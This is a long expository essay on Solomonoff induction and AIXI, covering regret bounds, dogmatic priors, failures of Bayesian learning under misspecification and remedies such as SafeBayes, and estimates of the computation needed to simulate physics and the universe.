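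Under this reading, the class contains every method of prediction that a program can carry out. If the original Church–Turing thesis is right, the class includes every method that people could follow by fixed rules. Demski and Garrabrant therefore say that AIXI assumes that all algorithms are computable, not that the world is. An uncomputable world would put the reasoner at a disadvantage only if some rival could exploit that world by a method that no program could imitate. Sterkenburg compares this with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's argument that induction will work if any method does, even though nobody can prove in advance that it will.

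Low regret doesn't guarantee good predictions. Leike describes a source that always produces a symbol to which the predictor has given a probability of at most one half. The Solomonoff reasoner would lose at least one bit per observation on this source forever. By the regret bound, the total loss of every computable predictor would also be at least one bit per observation, minus a fixed number of bits.

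The regret bound also doesn't imply that the reasoner's predictions become accurate on every string where some rival's do. Sterkenburg points out that this claim is too strong, and a small calculation shows why it doesn't follow from the bound. Suppose that from day 2 onward, a rival gives what happens on day t a probability of 1 − 1/t. Its predictions approach certainty, but by day n it has lost log₂ n bits. A reasoner could predict perfectly on most days but lose one bit on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Its total loss would never exceed the rival's, yet it would keep returning to days when it gave what happened a probability of only 1/2.

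### A coin with an uncomputable bias

Suppose we number all the programs and let r be the number between 0 and 1 whose nth binary digit is 1 if program n eventually halts and 0 if it doesn't. No program can produce all the digits of r, so the law of a coin that lands heads with probability r is not in the Solomonoff reasoner's class of hypotheses.

Merging fails in this world. The fraction of heads will almost certainly approach r in the long run, but the Solomonoff reasoner assigns that outcome probability zero, and no number of flips will raise it. Leike doesn't count this against the Solomonoff prior, because the statistician Daniil Ryabko proved that no predictor merges with every possible coin.

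The flips are still easy to predict. A Bayesian can consider every bias of the coin equally likely, as the earlier one did with every fraction of black ravens. After n flips with k heads, the next head then has a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2). Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced this rule, and a short program can compute it. Hutter uses it to prove that the reasoner copes with uncomputable biases. The reasoner's regret against Laplace's rule is at most the length of that program, and the rule's regret against the true coin is typically about ½ log₂ n bits. For a roughly fair coin, the rule's regret is about 10 bits after a million flips and 15 bits after a billion. The total grows without limit, so the guarantee is weaker than for a computable bias, but the regret per flip approaches zero.

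As with the constants of nature, the logarithm appears because only about ½ log₂ n binary digits of the bias can affect the first n predictions. To learn the first 20 digits of r, an observer would need around 4²⁰ flips, or roughly a trillion.

When some predictor in the class is good enough, the reasoner predicts well without believing the truth. Even then, its posterior weights may never settle on one hypothesis, as Demski and Garrabrant warn in their MIRI essay.

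### A box that solves the halting problem

The computer engineer Wei Dai has raised the harder case of the halting box. People who tested the box many times and never found an error would become confident that it was always right. The Solomonoff reasoner never could, because it has no hypothesis in which the box is always right. The supposedly ideal reasoner would then seem more closed-minded than an ordinary person.

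Defenders reply that believing in the box doesn't help anyone predict its next answer. A good test is a box that prints the binary digits of Chaitin's constant, the probability that a randomly chosen program halts. The first 20 digits are enough to work out whether each program of up to 20 bits halts. But no program can beat coin-flipping at guessing the digits by more than a fixed number of bits in total. A person who knew exactly what the box was printing would lose about one bit per digit, and so would the Solomonoff reasoner.

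A box that goes through the programs in order and prints "halts" or "doesn't halt" for each is far easier for the Solomonoff reasoner to predict. Suppose that k of the first million programs halt. A program that contains the numbers k and one million can run all million programs side by side until k of them have halted, then print "halts" for those and "doesn't halt" for the rest. Each number takes about 20 bits, plus a few to mark where it ends, so the reasoner's total loss over the million answers is only around 50 bits plus the length of the instructions, compared with a million bits for guessing. No single program gives every answer correctly, since k changes as the list grows, but the regret against a perfect oracle grows only with the logarithm of the number of answers. A computable predictor couldn't safely use this method, because if its value of k were too high, it would wait forever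 for another program to halt.

The reasoner can also use the box to predict other things. If two boxes print the same digits of Chaitin's constant one after the other, the rule "copy the first box" is computable, and the reasoner will soon rely on it. The regret bound guarantees this, because the copying rule would beat the reasoner by an unlimited amount if the reasoner kept dismissing the agreement as a coincidence, as some critics suspect it would. In the same way, the reasoner could learn to expect mathematicians' later proofs to agree with the box's output.

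These replies answer the objection for prediction if the rivals are computable. A person whose intuition gave them the digits of Chaitin's constant would predict the first box perfectly, and the reasoner would fall behind by another bit with every digit. There is no evidence that such people exist, but in a universe with halting boxes it would be less obvious that brains could do only what programs can. The objection still holds for description, because a person can state in one sentence what the box does.

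### Why the bound does not cover actions

The regret bound compares two predictors on the same string. An agent's actions affect what it observes, so two agents that choose differently would see different strings and can't be compared this way. Leike gives an example with two environments. In the first, pressing the left button brings a reward of 1 at every step forever, and pressing the right button brings 0 forever. In the second, the buttons are swapped. The agent can choose only once. Whichever button it prefers, in one of the environments it will be m points behind the better choice after m steps. Having both environments in its class doesn't help, because it learns which one is real only after pressing the button.

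Theorists have nevertheless proved several results about how well AIXI and similar agents act. Leike reviews them in his thesis, assuming throughout that the true environment is in the agent's class. One result concerns Thompson sampling, an alternative to AIXI in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to the posterior weights, does what would be best if that hypothesis were true, and after a while picks again.

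| Result | Does AIXI have it? | What it requires of the true environment |
|---|---|---|
| The highest expected reward, averaged over the prior | Yes, by definition | That it be a random draw from AIXI's own prior |
| Pareto optimality: no other policy does at least as well in every environment of the class and better in one | Yes, but so does every policy | Nothing, but it gives no assurance about environments outside the class |
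| Correct forecasts of the rewards from its own way of acting | Yes, in the long run | That it be in the class |
| Expected rewards that approach the best still attainable | No, but Thompson sampling has it | That it be in the class |
| A shortfall in total reward that becomes negligible per step | No, but Thompson sampling has it if distant rewards count in a suitable way | That it be in the class and let agents recover from mistakes |

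Leike proves that every policy is Pareto optimal when the class contains all computable environments. For any policy, even one that does nothing, some environment in the class rewards that policy's choices and punishes departures from them, so every rival does worse there. Pareto optimality is the only result in the table that doesn't require the true environment to be in the class, but it gives no reason to choose one policy over another. Demski and Garrabrant conclude in the MIRI essay that nobody knows whether AIXI acts well without realizability. Under the expert reading, AIXI's predictions still have a guarantee in an uncomputable world, but no corresponding theorem covers its decisions.

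### A prior that makes AIXI obey

AIXI can act badly even when the true world is among its hypotheses. In 2015 Leike and Hutter constructed a "dogmatic prior" that can make AIXI follow almost any computable policy, including a very bad one.

The construction starts with an ordinary Solomonoff prior over environments and a policy for the agent to follow. Each environment gets a twin that behaves identically as long as the agent follows the policy. If the agent departs from it, the twin gives zero reward from then on. The dogmatic prior puts 99% of the total weight on the twins and 1% on the ordinary versions.

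Suppose that the agent has two levers. The left one pays 0.1 per step and the right one pays 1, the highest possible reward. The policy is always to pull the left lever. Once the agent has learned what the left lever pays, it expects about 0.1 per step from obeying. If it pulls the right lever, it expects at most

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.01.

So the agent pulls the left lever. Each environment and its twin assign the same probability to what it sees next, so the twins keep 99% of the weight and the calculation gives the same result at the next step. The agent keeps pulling the left lever forever and loses 0.9 per step. It would disobey only if its expected reward from obeying fell to 0.01 or less.

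This agent's class includes the true environment, with a hundredth of its usual weight. For a predictor, that lower weight would raise the limit on total regret by less than 7 bits. The agent's forecasts are also accurate, since the left lever gives exactly the reward it expects. It is wrong only about what would happen if it pulled the right lever, and it never does, so the mistake is never corrected. Leike describes a worse case, in which the agent earns a point for each bit it guesses correctly. A dogmatic prior can make it follow a policy that gets only one bit in three right, while random guessing would get half.

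Leike acknowledges that the universal machines behind such a prior are unnatural, but he knows of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. Markus Müller tried to define one in 2010 by measuring how easily universal machines simulate one another, and found that this method doesn't single out any stable set of weights. Changing the universal machine adds only a constant to a predictor's maximum regret, but Leike's examples show that it can completely change what AIXI does. He therefore regards AIXI as a theory of intelligence only relative to a choice of prior.

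An agent using Thompson sampling would eventually switch from the left lever to the right, because in about one pick in a hundred it would act on an ordinary environment instead of a twin. It would then receive a reward of 1 and rule out every twin at once. But if a twin were the true environment, pulling the right lever would eliminate all the agent's future rewards. Its behavior would still satisfy Leike's theorem about Thompson sampling, because no action could earn it anything after that.

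## How does Bayesian learning go wrong when every hypothesis is false?

The regret bound limits only how much more log loss a Bayesian learner can suffer than each of its own hypotheses. Scientists also use Bayes' rule to estimate quantities, to judge how sure they should be, and to look for causes. When every hypothesis in the class is false, which statisticians call misspecification, Bayesian learning sometimes still does these other jobs well and sometimes fails badly.

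### The nearest false hypothesis

Suppose that a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and the class contains only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 50% of the time and that it does so 80% of the time. Both are false, but 50% is closer to the truth. The usual measure of closeness here is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If p(a) is the true probability of an outcome a, and h(a) is the probability that hypothesis h gives it, then

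D(p ‖ h) = Σ p(a) · log₂ (p(a) / h(a)), summed over the possible outcomes.

The divergence is the average extra log loss, in bits per observation, from predicting with h instead of the true probabilities. It is zero only if h gives the true probabilities, and it is infinite if h gives no probability to something that can happen. For the coin, the divergence is 0.029 bits for the 50% hypothesis and 0.151 bits for the 80% hypothesis.

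Each flip changes the logarithm of the odds between the two hypotheses by the difference in their log loss. On average, this difference favors the 50% hypothesis by 0.151 − 0.029 = 0.122 bits per flip. After 1,000 independent flips, the odds in its favor will have grown by a factor of around 2¹²². The reasoner becomes practically certain of the 50% hypothesis, which is false but is the better of the two.

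Statisticians call this best hypothesis the Kullback-Leibler projection of the truth onto the class. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior weight ends up on a limited set of hypotheses, even if none of them is true. The set can contain more than one hypothesis, and Berk gave an example in which the weights within it never converge. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved that the posterior weight concentrates near the projection in much larger classes, provided that the class isn't too rich and the prior gives enough weight to hypotheses close to the projection.

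### Three coins

Laplace's rule is a mixture over all possible biases of a coin, and every hypothesis in the mixture treats the flips as independent. If the flips follow a pattern in which each depends on earlier ones, every hypothesis is false and the class is misspecified.

If the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, the forecast settles on 1/2. This is the correct long-run frequency, and no other fixed bias would predict better. But the reasoner loses about one bit on every flip, while someone who noticed the pattern would lose nothing.

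If the coin lands heads once, then tails twice, then heads four times, and so on, with each run twice as long as the last, the forecast never converges.

| Flips so far | Block just finished | Laplace's probability of heads | Next block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 heads | 0.667 | 8 tails |
| 15 | 8 tails | 0.353 | 16 heads |
| 31 | 16 heads | 0.667 | 32 tails |
| 63 | 32 tails | 0.338 | 64 heads |
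| 127 | 64 heads | 0.667 | 128 tails |

At the start of each block, the rule gives about two-thirds probability to the side that won't appear until the next block. The forecast takes a third of the block to move back past 1/2, and the blocks keep getting longer. In the block of 524,288 flips, the rule favors the wrong side for about 175,000 flips in a row. Its average loss is about 0.92 bits per flip, only slightly better than the 1 bit from always predicting 1/2.

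The reasoner also becomes very confident in each wrong answer. After 20 blocks, or about a million flips, nearly all the posterior weight is within 0.001 of a bias of 1/3. A million flips later, it is concentrated just as tightly around 2/3. Berk's result doesn't apply because the flips aren't independent draws from a fixed distribution, so there is no fixed truth for a hypothesis to be closest to.

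Bayesian learning can also go wrong when the observations are independent. Suppose the coin is fair, but the class contains only two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 1/3 and that it is 2/3. Each head doubles the odds in favor of 2/3, and each tail halves them. If the two hypotheses start with equal weight, the base-2 logarithm of the odds is therefore the number of heads minus the number of tails. This difference follows a random walk, moving up or down by one with each flip.

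After 100 flips, a random walk is typically about 10 steps from its start, which here means odds of 1,024 (2¹⁰) to 1. The reasoner has about a 37% chance of holding odds at least that high for one of the two hypotheses, even though both are false and equally far from the truth. After 10,000 flips, odds of 2¹⁰⁰ to 1 are typical. The walk also keeps returning to zero, on average about 800 times in the first million flips, so the reasoner will keep changing its mind forever.

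Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, analyze the same situation with hypotheses of 0.2 and 0.8. They mention a conjecture by Yang that this effect explains why Bayesian methods for reconstructing evolutionary trees are often overconfident. They also show that misspecification slows learning when one hypothesis is better. If the true probability of heads is 0.6, then 0.8 is the better hypothesis, but it has about a one in ten chance of not being ahead after 50 flips. If 0.8 were exactly right, that chance would be less than one in 10,000.

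### Five ways to be wrong

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) lists five things that can go wrong without realizability, which matter if we need more from a reasoner than low log loss. The reasoner's posterior may oscillate forever, its probabilities may be miscalibrated, and it may be badly wrong about statistics such as the mean, about hidden variables and about causal structure. The paper doesn't give examples, but simple ones are easy to construct, and the earlier coin examples include two of oscillation.

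A forecaster is calibrated if events they give a probability of 2/3 happen about 2/3 of the time. The reasoner with the fair coin isn't calibrated, because after many flips its forecasts for heads are nearly always close to 1/3 or 2/3, but heads comes up half the time in either case.

Estimates can be miscalibrated too. Suppose a faulty sensor reports each toss of a fair coin ten times, and the reasoner takes the reports for ten separate tosses. It will estimate the bias correctly in the long run, but it will think it has ten times as much evidence as it does. Its 95% intervals for the bias will contain the true value only about 46% of the time. More tosses make the intervals narrower but no more reliable. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026), a review of the field, makes the general point that the influence of a poor prior fades as data accumulate, but the influence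 of a false model usually doesn't.

A reasoner can get the mean wrong with almost no increase in log loss. Suppose a lottery ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of paying a billion dollars, so it is worth $1,000 on average. If the reasoner's only hypotheses are that the chance is two in a million or one in ten, it settles on two in a million and values the ticket at $2,000. This error adds less than half a bit of log loss per million tickets. If the prize were a thousand times larger, the error in the mean would also be a thousand times larger, but the log loss would not change.

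Log loss can also be too sensitive. Jewson explains that the loss grows without limit as a probability approaches zero, so a single stray observation can move the projection a long way. Suppose 99 measurements lie near 0 and someone mistypes the hundredth as 1,000. If every hypothesis is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the prior is nearly flat, the reasoner will conclude that the center is about 10, give or take 0.1, even though no measurement is near 10.

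A reasoner can predict its observations well and still be wrong about a hidden variable. For example, a thermometer in a cold store might read three degrees Celsius too low, while every hypothesis in the class assumes it is accurate apart from a little noise. The reasoner can learn how the readings change with the season and the time of day, and predict tomorrow's readings as well as anyone could. But when the thermometer reads −1°C, the reasoner will believe the air is close to that temperature, when it is actually at 2°C and the food is thawing.

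A reasoner that lacks the true hypothesis can predict well and still be wrong about causes. For example, a hidden timer switches on lamp A every evening and lamp B a second later. A reasoner with no hypothesis that includes a timer concludes that light from A triggers B, and it predicts B perfectly. But if it unscrews A's bulb to keep B dark, B still comes on because the timer controls both lamps.

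Realizability wouldn't fully fix these last two mistakes. As with the wheel behind the screen, observation alone wouldn't favor a hypothesis with a timer over the old one. Only an experiment, such as unscrewing the bulb, can distinguish between them. Realizability ensures that the true explanation has some weight when the experiment takes place.

### A wrong curve that predicts well

Grünwald and van Ommen found that Bayesian versions of linear regression, one of the most common tools in statistics, can fail. Each hypothesis predicts a quantity Y as a weighted sum of inputs X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on, plus random noise. Their hypotheses could use up to 50 inputs, with any weights and any amount of noise. The only restriction that mattered was that the noise had to be equally large for all values of the inputs.

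In the control experiment, this restriction was true. Y was 0.1 × (X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄) plus noise with a variance of 1/40, and the other 46 inputs were irrelevant. In the misspecified experiment, each data point depended on a fair coin flip. On tails, the computer generated the point as before but with twice the noise variance. On heads, it set Y and all the inputs to zero.

The average noise variance was still 1/40, and the class still contained the correct formula for Y. The hypothesis that combined this formula with the correct average noise was the Kullback-Leibler projection. The points at zero fit the formula perfectly, so they might seem to make learning easier.

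Over 30 runs of each experiment, Bayesian learning worked very well in the control and badly in the misspecified case. Until the reasoner had seen about 100 points, its average squared error was about three times that of the best hypothesis. It put most of its posterior weight on complicated formulas with many irrelevant inputs, and it was overconfident about its accuracy. It eventually recovered, but recovery took much more data when the class allowed 100 inputs. The extra inputs did no harm in the control. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that the reasoner would never recover with infinitely many inputs. Grünwald and Langford proved in 2007 that this can happen with a more artificial model.

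None of this violates the regret bound, because the reasoner's log loss was very low. By about the 90th point, it had beaten the best single hypothesis by more than 43 bits. If the data had come from a hypothesis drawn from the prior, the chance of such a lead would have been less than one in ten trillion. Grünwald and van Ommen call such a lead hypercompression.

The lead came from averaging. The complicated formulas fit the noisy points closely, so each could have a low noise level. At zero, they all predicted that Y would be close to zero, which made the mixture's forecast there very sharp and accurate. Elsewhere their predictions differed, so the mixture's forecast was more spread out, though its center was wrong. Averaging reduced the log loss at zero by more than it increased it elsewhere. In effect, combining wrong formulas let the mixture represent varying noise, which no single hypothesis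 could express.

It is unclear how often this happens in practice. Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose an "evil" example, and that an analyst who plotted the data would probably have picked another model. When they added a little noise to the easy points, the same problems appeared on a smaller scale. But the experiments show that adding hypotheses can make Bayesian learning worse at a task we care about, even when one of the original hypotheses does that task well.

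### Slower updating

Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to learn more slowly. They raise each hypothesis's probability for the data to a power η, called the learning rate:

new weight of h ∝ w(h) · h(x)^η.

A learning rate of 1 gives Bayes' rule, and a rate of 0 means the reasoner never learns. For the sensor that reports every toss ten times, a rate of 1/10 is right because each toss then counts once.

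The rate is hard to choose without knowing what is wrong with the hypotheses. Grünwald and van Ommen use SafeBayes, which tries 25 rates between 1 and 1/256. For each rate, it goes through the data in order and calculates the expected log loss of predicting the next point with a single hypothesis, drawn at random according to the current weights. It then chooses the rate with the lowest total. A mixture that predicts well only because its hypotheses' errors cancel scores poorly, since the individual hypotheses predict badly.

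In the misspecified experiment, SafeBayes usually chose a learning rate of around 0.4. It needed about twice as much data as in the control to reach the same accuracy, which is as good as one could expect when half of the points contain almost no information. In the control, it did only slightly worse than ordinary Bayes. Choosing the rate by ordinary Bayesian methods didn't work, because they select for low log loss, which favors rates close to 1. Grünwald and van Ommen recommend using Bayes' rule unchanged if only log loss matters.

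Slower updating can't make up for a class with no good hypotheses. On the coin with growing blocks, Laplace's rule swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 at any fixed learning rate above zero. With the fair coin and the hypotheses 1/3 and 2/3, the typical odds after 100 flips are 2 to 1 at a learning rate of 0.1, instead of about 1,000 to 1 with ordinary Bayesian updating. But even at the lower rate, the odds reach about 1,000 to 1 after 10,000 flips. To keep them modest forever, the rate would have to shrink as the number of flips grows.

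Jewson describes a way to justify these modified updates without assuming that any hypothesis is true. Bayes' rule gives the weights that minimize the sum of the hypotheses' weighted average log loss and the weights' divergence from the prior. One can therefore see it as a compromise between fitting the data and keeping one's earlier opinions. A learning rate below 1 gives the data less influence. One can also replace log loss with a penalty that stops growing for extreme observations, so that a mistyped 1,000 no longer moves the estimate to 10.

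This freedom means statisticians must also decide how to set the learning rate. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) notes that existing methods reflect different goals. For example, the method in *On robust Bayesian causal inference* (2025) judges a rate by how accurately the posterior estimates a causal effect. Another approach chooses the rate so that the reasoner's intervals contain the true value as often as they should, so a 90% interval would contain it 90% of the time. But *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026) points out that the chosen rate may differ for 90% and 95% intervals.

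A single rate may also fail to correct the uncertainty about several quantities at once. *Location–Scale Calibration for Generalized Posteriors* (2025) explains that one rate can do so only in a special case, roughly when the reasoner is equally overconfident about all of them. If the faulty sensor reported one coin's tosses ten times and another's only twice, the first coin would need a rate of 1/10 and the second a rate of 1/2.

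McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, instead choose the weights by how well the weighted average predicts. If one hypothesis is true, the weights concentrate on it, much as they do under Bayes' rule. If none is true, the weights can stay spread over several hypotheses however much data arrives. This works very well for the fair coin, because giving the hypotheses 1/3 and 2/3 equal weight produces a forecast of exactly 1/2. Bayes' rule gives them equal weight only momentarily, each time the random walk crosses zero. The method deliberately favors averages that predict better than the individual hypotheses, so it is more suitable for forecasting than for finding the correct formula.

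### Does a class of all programs avoid these failures?

Many of these examples depend on a small hypothesis class. The coin with growing blocks follows a simple rule, so the Solomonoff prior gives some weight to a program that predicts it perfectly. If that program were 500 bits longer than the one for Laplace's rule, it would overtake Laplace's rule within about 550 flips, and the swings in the forecast would soon disappear. The alternating coin is even easier to learn under this prior.

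The class of all programs also has some protection against what happened in the regression experiments. Grünwald and van Ommen argue that this kind of failure can't occur in a class that is closed under averaging, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its hypotheses. A program can run two others and average their forecasts, so a class of all programs that includes the hypotheses 1/3 and 2/3 also includes the fair coin. The Solomonoff mixture is itself one of the hypotheses, because a short program can make the universal machine treat the rest of the tape as fresh input. Unlike the regression mixture, it therefore can't outperform every hypothesis in its class. Grünwald and van Ommen were discussing independent data, so their argument is encouraging for Solomonoff's reasoner but doesn't prove that it is safe.

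Some of the five failures remain possible. For the coin with an uncomputable bias, the posterior weight must keep moving to programs that contain more digits of the bias, but this is fairly harmless because the forecasts still improve. Calibration is harder to guarantee, because the regret bound doesn't directly rule out systematic errors in the reasoner's forecasts. A rival that corrected such an error would first have to compute those forecasts, which no program can do.

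The reasoner could learn the true odds of the lottery, but it might take a long time. If "two in a million" had a program ten bits shorter than "one in a million", the shorter program would keep the larger weight for around 23 million tickets. Mistakes about hidden variables and causes can last forever, because when two programs predict the same observations, the Solomonoff prior always gives the shorter one more weight, whether or not it is true.

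A reasoner that can run only programs that need little computation loses much of this protection. Laplace's rule is such a program, since it needs only two running counts, and it fails on the growing blocks. A limit on running time can also exclude averages of models. Suppose two slow weather models each use nearly all the allowed time, and one predicts too much rain while the other predicts too little. Their average might be better than either, but a single program that computed it would take twice as long and exceed the limit.

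The reasoner could get around this by reusing the forecasts it has already computed, but it would still have to decide which averages to include. With 100 models, there are about 10³⁰ groups to average, even if every model in a group gets equal weight. If the reasoner leaves out the right average, its odds between the wet model and the dry model may wander as they did for the fair coin, making it nearly certain of one and later of the other. Weather, markets and other people all take a lot of computation to predict, so a reasoner with a modest computer may face this situation most of the time.

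## How much computation does one complete physical theory demand?

A program's weight under the Solomonoff prior depends on its length but not on its running time. A program that counts from 1 to 2⁴⁰⁰ before printing its first symbol is one line long, so it starts with far more weight than any detailed model of the weather. But it takes about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ steps to print anything.

A physical theory can likewise be a short program that takes enormously long to run. One reader of the falling-apple post guessed that general relativity and quantum field theory would fit in a kilobyte of code. Even if that is right, we can't infer from the code's length how long a computer would take to compute a frame of webcam video from it.

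### Storing a quantum state

Quantum mechanics is the main reason for the long running times. The simplest quantum particles have two basic states, such as a spin that points up or down. Two numbers called amplitudes describe such a particle, and their squared sizes are the probabilities of finding the spin up or down. Two particles need four amplitudes, one for each combination of spins, and n particles need 2ⁿ. A separate pair of amplitudes for each particle would leave out the links that interactions create between particles.

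*Universal Quantum Simulators* (Lloyd, 1996) gives the example of 40 particles. Describing their state takes 2⁴⁰, or about 10¹², numbers called amplitudes, and the direct way to calculate how the state changes uses a table with 10²⁴ entries. At 16 bytes per amplitude, the state alone would fill about 18 terabytes. Each additional particle doubles the number of amplitudes, so 300 particles would need about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and even a speck of dust contains trillions of atoms.

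Richard Feynman drew attention to this problem in a 1981 talk, published as *Simulating Physics with Computers* (1982). He wanted a computer whose size grew only in proportion to the volume of space and time it simulated. He noticed that ordinary probability raises a similar problem, because a table of probabilities for every arrangement of particles also grows exponentially with the number of particles. The computer can easily avoid storing this table by making random choices as it goes and following a single history. Over many runs, each outcome will come up about as often as it does in nature.

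Simulating one history chosen at random doesn't work in general for quantum mechanics on an ordinary computer. Amplitudes can be negative, so two histories that lead to the same outcome can cancel, and a program that follows only one of them will miss the cancellation.

An ordinary computer can still save memory by adding up the histories one at a time. Suppose 300 particles go through 1,000 elementary steps, each of which splits a history in two. To find the amplitude of one outcome, the computer multiplies the amplitudes along one history, adds the product to a running total, and starts on the next history. This takes only a few thousand bits of memory, but the computer must go through 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, histories. Storing the whole state and updating it at each step would take roughly 10⁹³ operations. No known method is fast for all quantum systems, though nobody has proved that ordinary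 computers need exponential time for this task.

### What a quantum computer changes

Feynman suggested building the computer out of quantum parts. Lloyd showed in 1996 that this works whenever each particle interacts with only a few others. The simulator represents each two-state particle by one quantum bit. It applies each interaction in turn for a very short time, then repeats the cycle until it has covered the whole period being simulated. The result isn't exact, because the real interactions happen at the same time, but the error shrinks as the time slices get shorter. Lloyd compares the method to parallel parking, in which a car that can't move sideways gets into a space by many small moves forward and back.

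For a fixed accuracy and a typical local system, the number of steps a quantum computer needs grows in proportion to the number of particles. In *Efficient Simulation of Quantum Systems by Quantum Computers*, Zalka (1996) similarly found that simulating a quantum system this way takes about as much computation as simulating the corresponding classical system on a conventional computer. This efficiency depends on the form of the laws. If any particle could affect any combination of the others arbitrarily, a quantum computer would need exponentially many steps, as a conventional one does.

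The running time of a theory's program depends on the machine much more than the program's length does. Changing the universal machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to a program, but switching from an ordinary computer to a quantum one seems to reduce some running times exponentially.

A quantum computer produces outcomes with the right frequencies, but a Bayesian needs to know the probability that the hypothesis assigned to the observed record. The simplest way to estimate this is to run the simulation many times and count the matches. For the Geiger counter with a one in ten chance of clicking each second, a typical 100-second record has a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁷, so only about one run in 10¹⁴ would reproduce it. Physicists avoid these repeated runs by calculating the decay rate directly, but nobody has a comparable formula for everything a webcam might record.

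### Chaos and cosmic history

Chaos also makes simulations longer, though less dramatically. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of the roughly 10²⁵ air molecules in an office, whose paths become unpredictable after a few collisions. If each collision multiplies an error by about 100, the computer needs about seven more binary digits of every starting position for each collision. A molecule in air collides several billion times per second, so predicting one second takes tens of billions of digits per position.

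If the initial state follows a simple rule, a short program can generate all these digits, so chaos slows the arithmetic without necessarily making the program longer. With schoolbook multiplication, doubling the length of the forecast multiplies the work by about eight, because there are twice as many steps and each takes four times as long. The work grows much more slowly than in the quantum problem, where adding one particle doubles it.

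A complete physical hypothesis also has to produce the observer before it can produce the observer's data. A program that starts from a simple state shortly after the Big Bang must simulate almost 14 billion years before it reaches the webcam's first frame. It could start yesterday instead, but it would then have to contain a description of the world at that time. Even one bit for each air molecule in the office would add 10²⁵ bits to the program and reduce its weight by a factor of 2 to the power of 10²⁵.

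The Solomonoff prior therefore strongly favors the early start, although it takes vastly more computation. If the laws involve chance, the program must also either list the outcomes of all the random events before the webcam, which adds bits to its length, or average over them, which adds to its running time.

### The capacity of the universe

Whether anyone could run such a program depends on how much computation is physically possible. In *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002), Lloyd estimated how much computation the universe could have done since the Big Bang. He started with a theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin, which shows that a quantum system with energy E can move from one distinguishable state to another at most 2E/πħ times per second, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. Lloyd counts each such change as one operation.

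He then applied this limit to all the matter within the horizon, the region from which light has had time to reach us. If ρ is the density of matter, c the speed of light and t the age of the universe, the energy is about ρc² × (ct)³. Multiplying by t and dividing by ħ gives

number of operations ≈ ρc⁵t⁴/ħ ≈ 10¹²⁰.

Lloyd estimated memory by calculating how many states the same energy could take if all matter turned into radiation, which gives about 10⁹⁰ bits. Including gravity might raise this to 10¹²⁰ bits, but he treats that figure as provisional because there is no complete quantum theory of gravity. His estimates ignore factors of ten or so and assume the standard account of the Big Bang.

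The amplitudes of 300 particles would therefore outnumber all the bits that the matter in the universe could store. The 2⁴⁰⁰ amplitudes of 400 particles would outnumber the operations that a computer made of the entire universe could have performed, so it could not have written each one down even once.

Lloyd also interprets his numbers as the minimum that a quantum computer would need to simulate the universe directly, by imitating every change of state. A simulator that skips some of those changes might need much less computation. Most of the energy in his calculation comes from the mass of ordinary matter, and by his formula a single hydrogen atom drifting through empty space performs about 10²⁴ operations per second. A simulator could instead calculate the atom's position only when needed.

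### The energy needed to simulate the Earth

In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, Vazza (2025) considers whether someone in a universe with our physics could be simulating ours. He converts the amount of information into energy by assuming that the simulator must store the maximum information a region of a given size and energy can hold (the Bekenstein bound), and that computing erases these bits, which releases at least a minimum amount of heat per bit. He also assumes that the computer runs at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang, because erasing a bit takes less energy in the cold.

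| What the simulator reproduces | Smallest detail | Bits | Energy in ergs (ten-millionths of a joule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The visible universe | 1.6 × 10⁻³³ cm | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ | 8.9 × 10¹⁰⁸ |
| The Earth | 1.6 × 10⁻³³ cm | 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ | about 3 × 10⁵⁹ |
| The Earth, less finely | 1.2 × 10⁻²¹ cm | 1.65 × 10⁵¹ | 4.3 × 10³⁵ |

The simulations in the first two rows include detail down to the Planck length, the scale at which physicists expect both quantum mechanics and gravity to matter. The universe would take about 3 × 10³⁰ times the energy that the visible universe contains. The finely detailed Earth would take about as much energy as a cluster of stars would release if all its mass became energy, and Vazza says each time step would need roughly the same amount again.

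The third row uses the coarsest resolution that Vazza thinks observations allow. Physicists have detected neutrinos with energies of about 10¹⁷ electronvolts, which can pass through the whole Earth and have a wavelength of 1.2 × 10⁻²¹ cm. The initial energy is only what the Sun emits in two minutes, but the simulation would be extremely slow. Following these neutrinos takes over 10³¹ time steps per simulated second. Even on a tiny black hole working as a computer, at the highest speed that quantum mechanics allows, one simulated second would take between 4.2 × 10¹³ and 3 × 10¹⁵ seconds. That is roughly 1.3 million to 100 million years. (Vazza converts the lower figure to 14 million years, which appears to be a slip.)

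These figures are less decisive than they look, because the Bekenstein bound is only an upper limit on the information the Earth could contain. The Earth has about 10⁵⁰ atoms, so at a thousand bits per atom the total would be 10⁵³ bits, compared with 10⁷⁵ in the second row. Vazza acknowledges that a description might need fewer bits than the bound but doubts that this could save several orders of magnitude, whereas the estimate from the number of atoms suggests a saving of about 22.

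A simulator doesn't have to erase every bit either. Feynman had already noted that computers can run on reversible rules, which erase nothing. Vazza replies that correcting errors still requires some erasure. But the energy would then depend on the number of errors, which could be far smaller than the number of bits processed. A simulator could also use the finest resolution only along the paths of neutrinos. If it could follow them with time steps of 10⁻²⁰ seconds, about the shortest interval anyone has measured directly, one simulated second would take at most a few hours.

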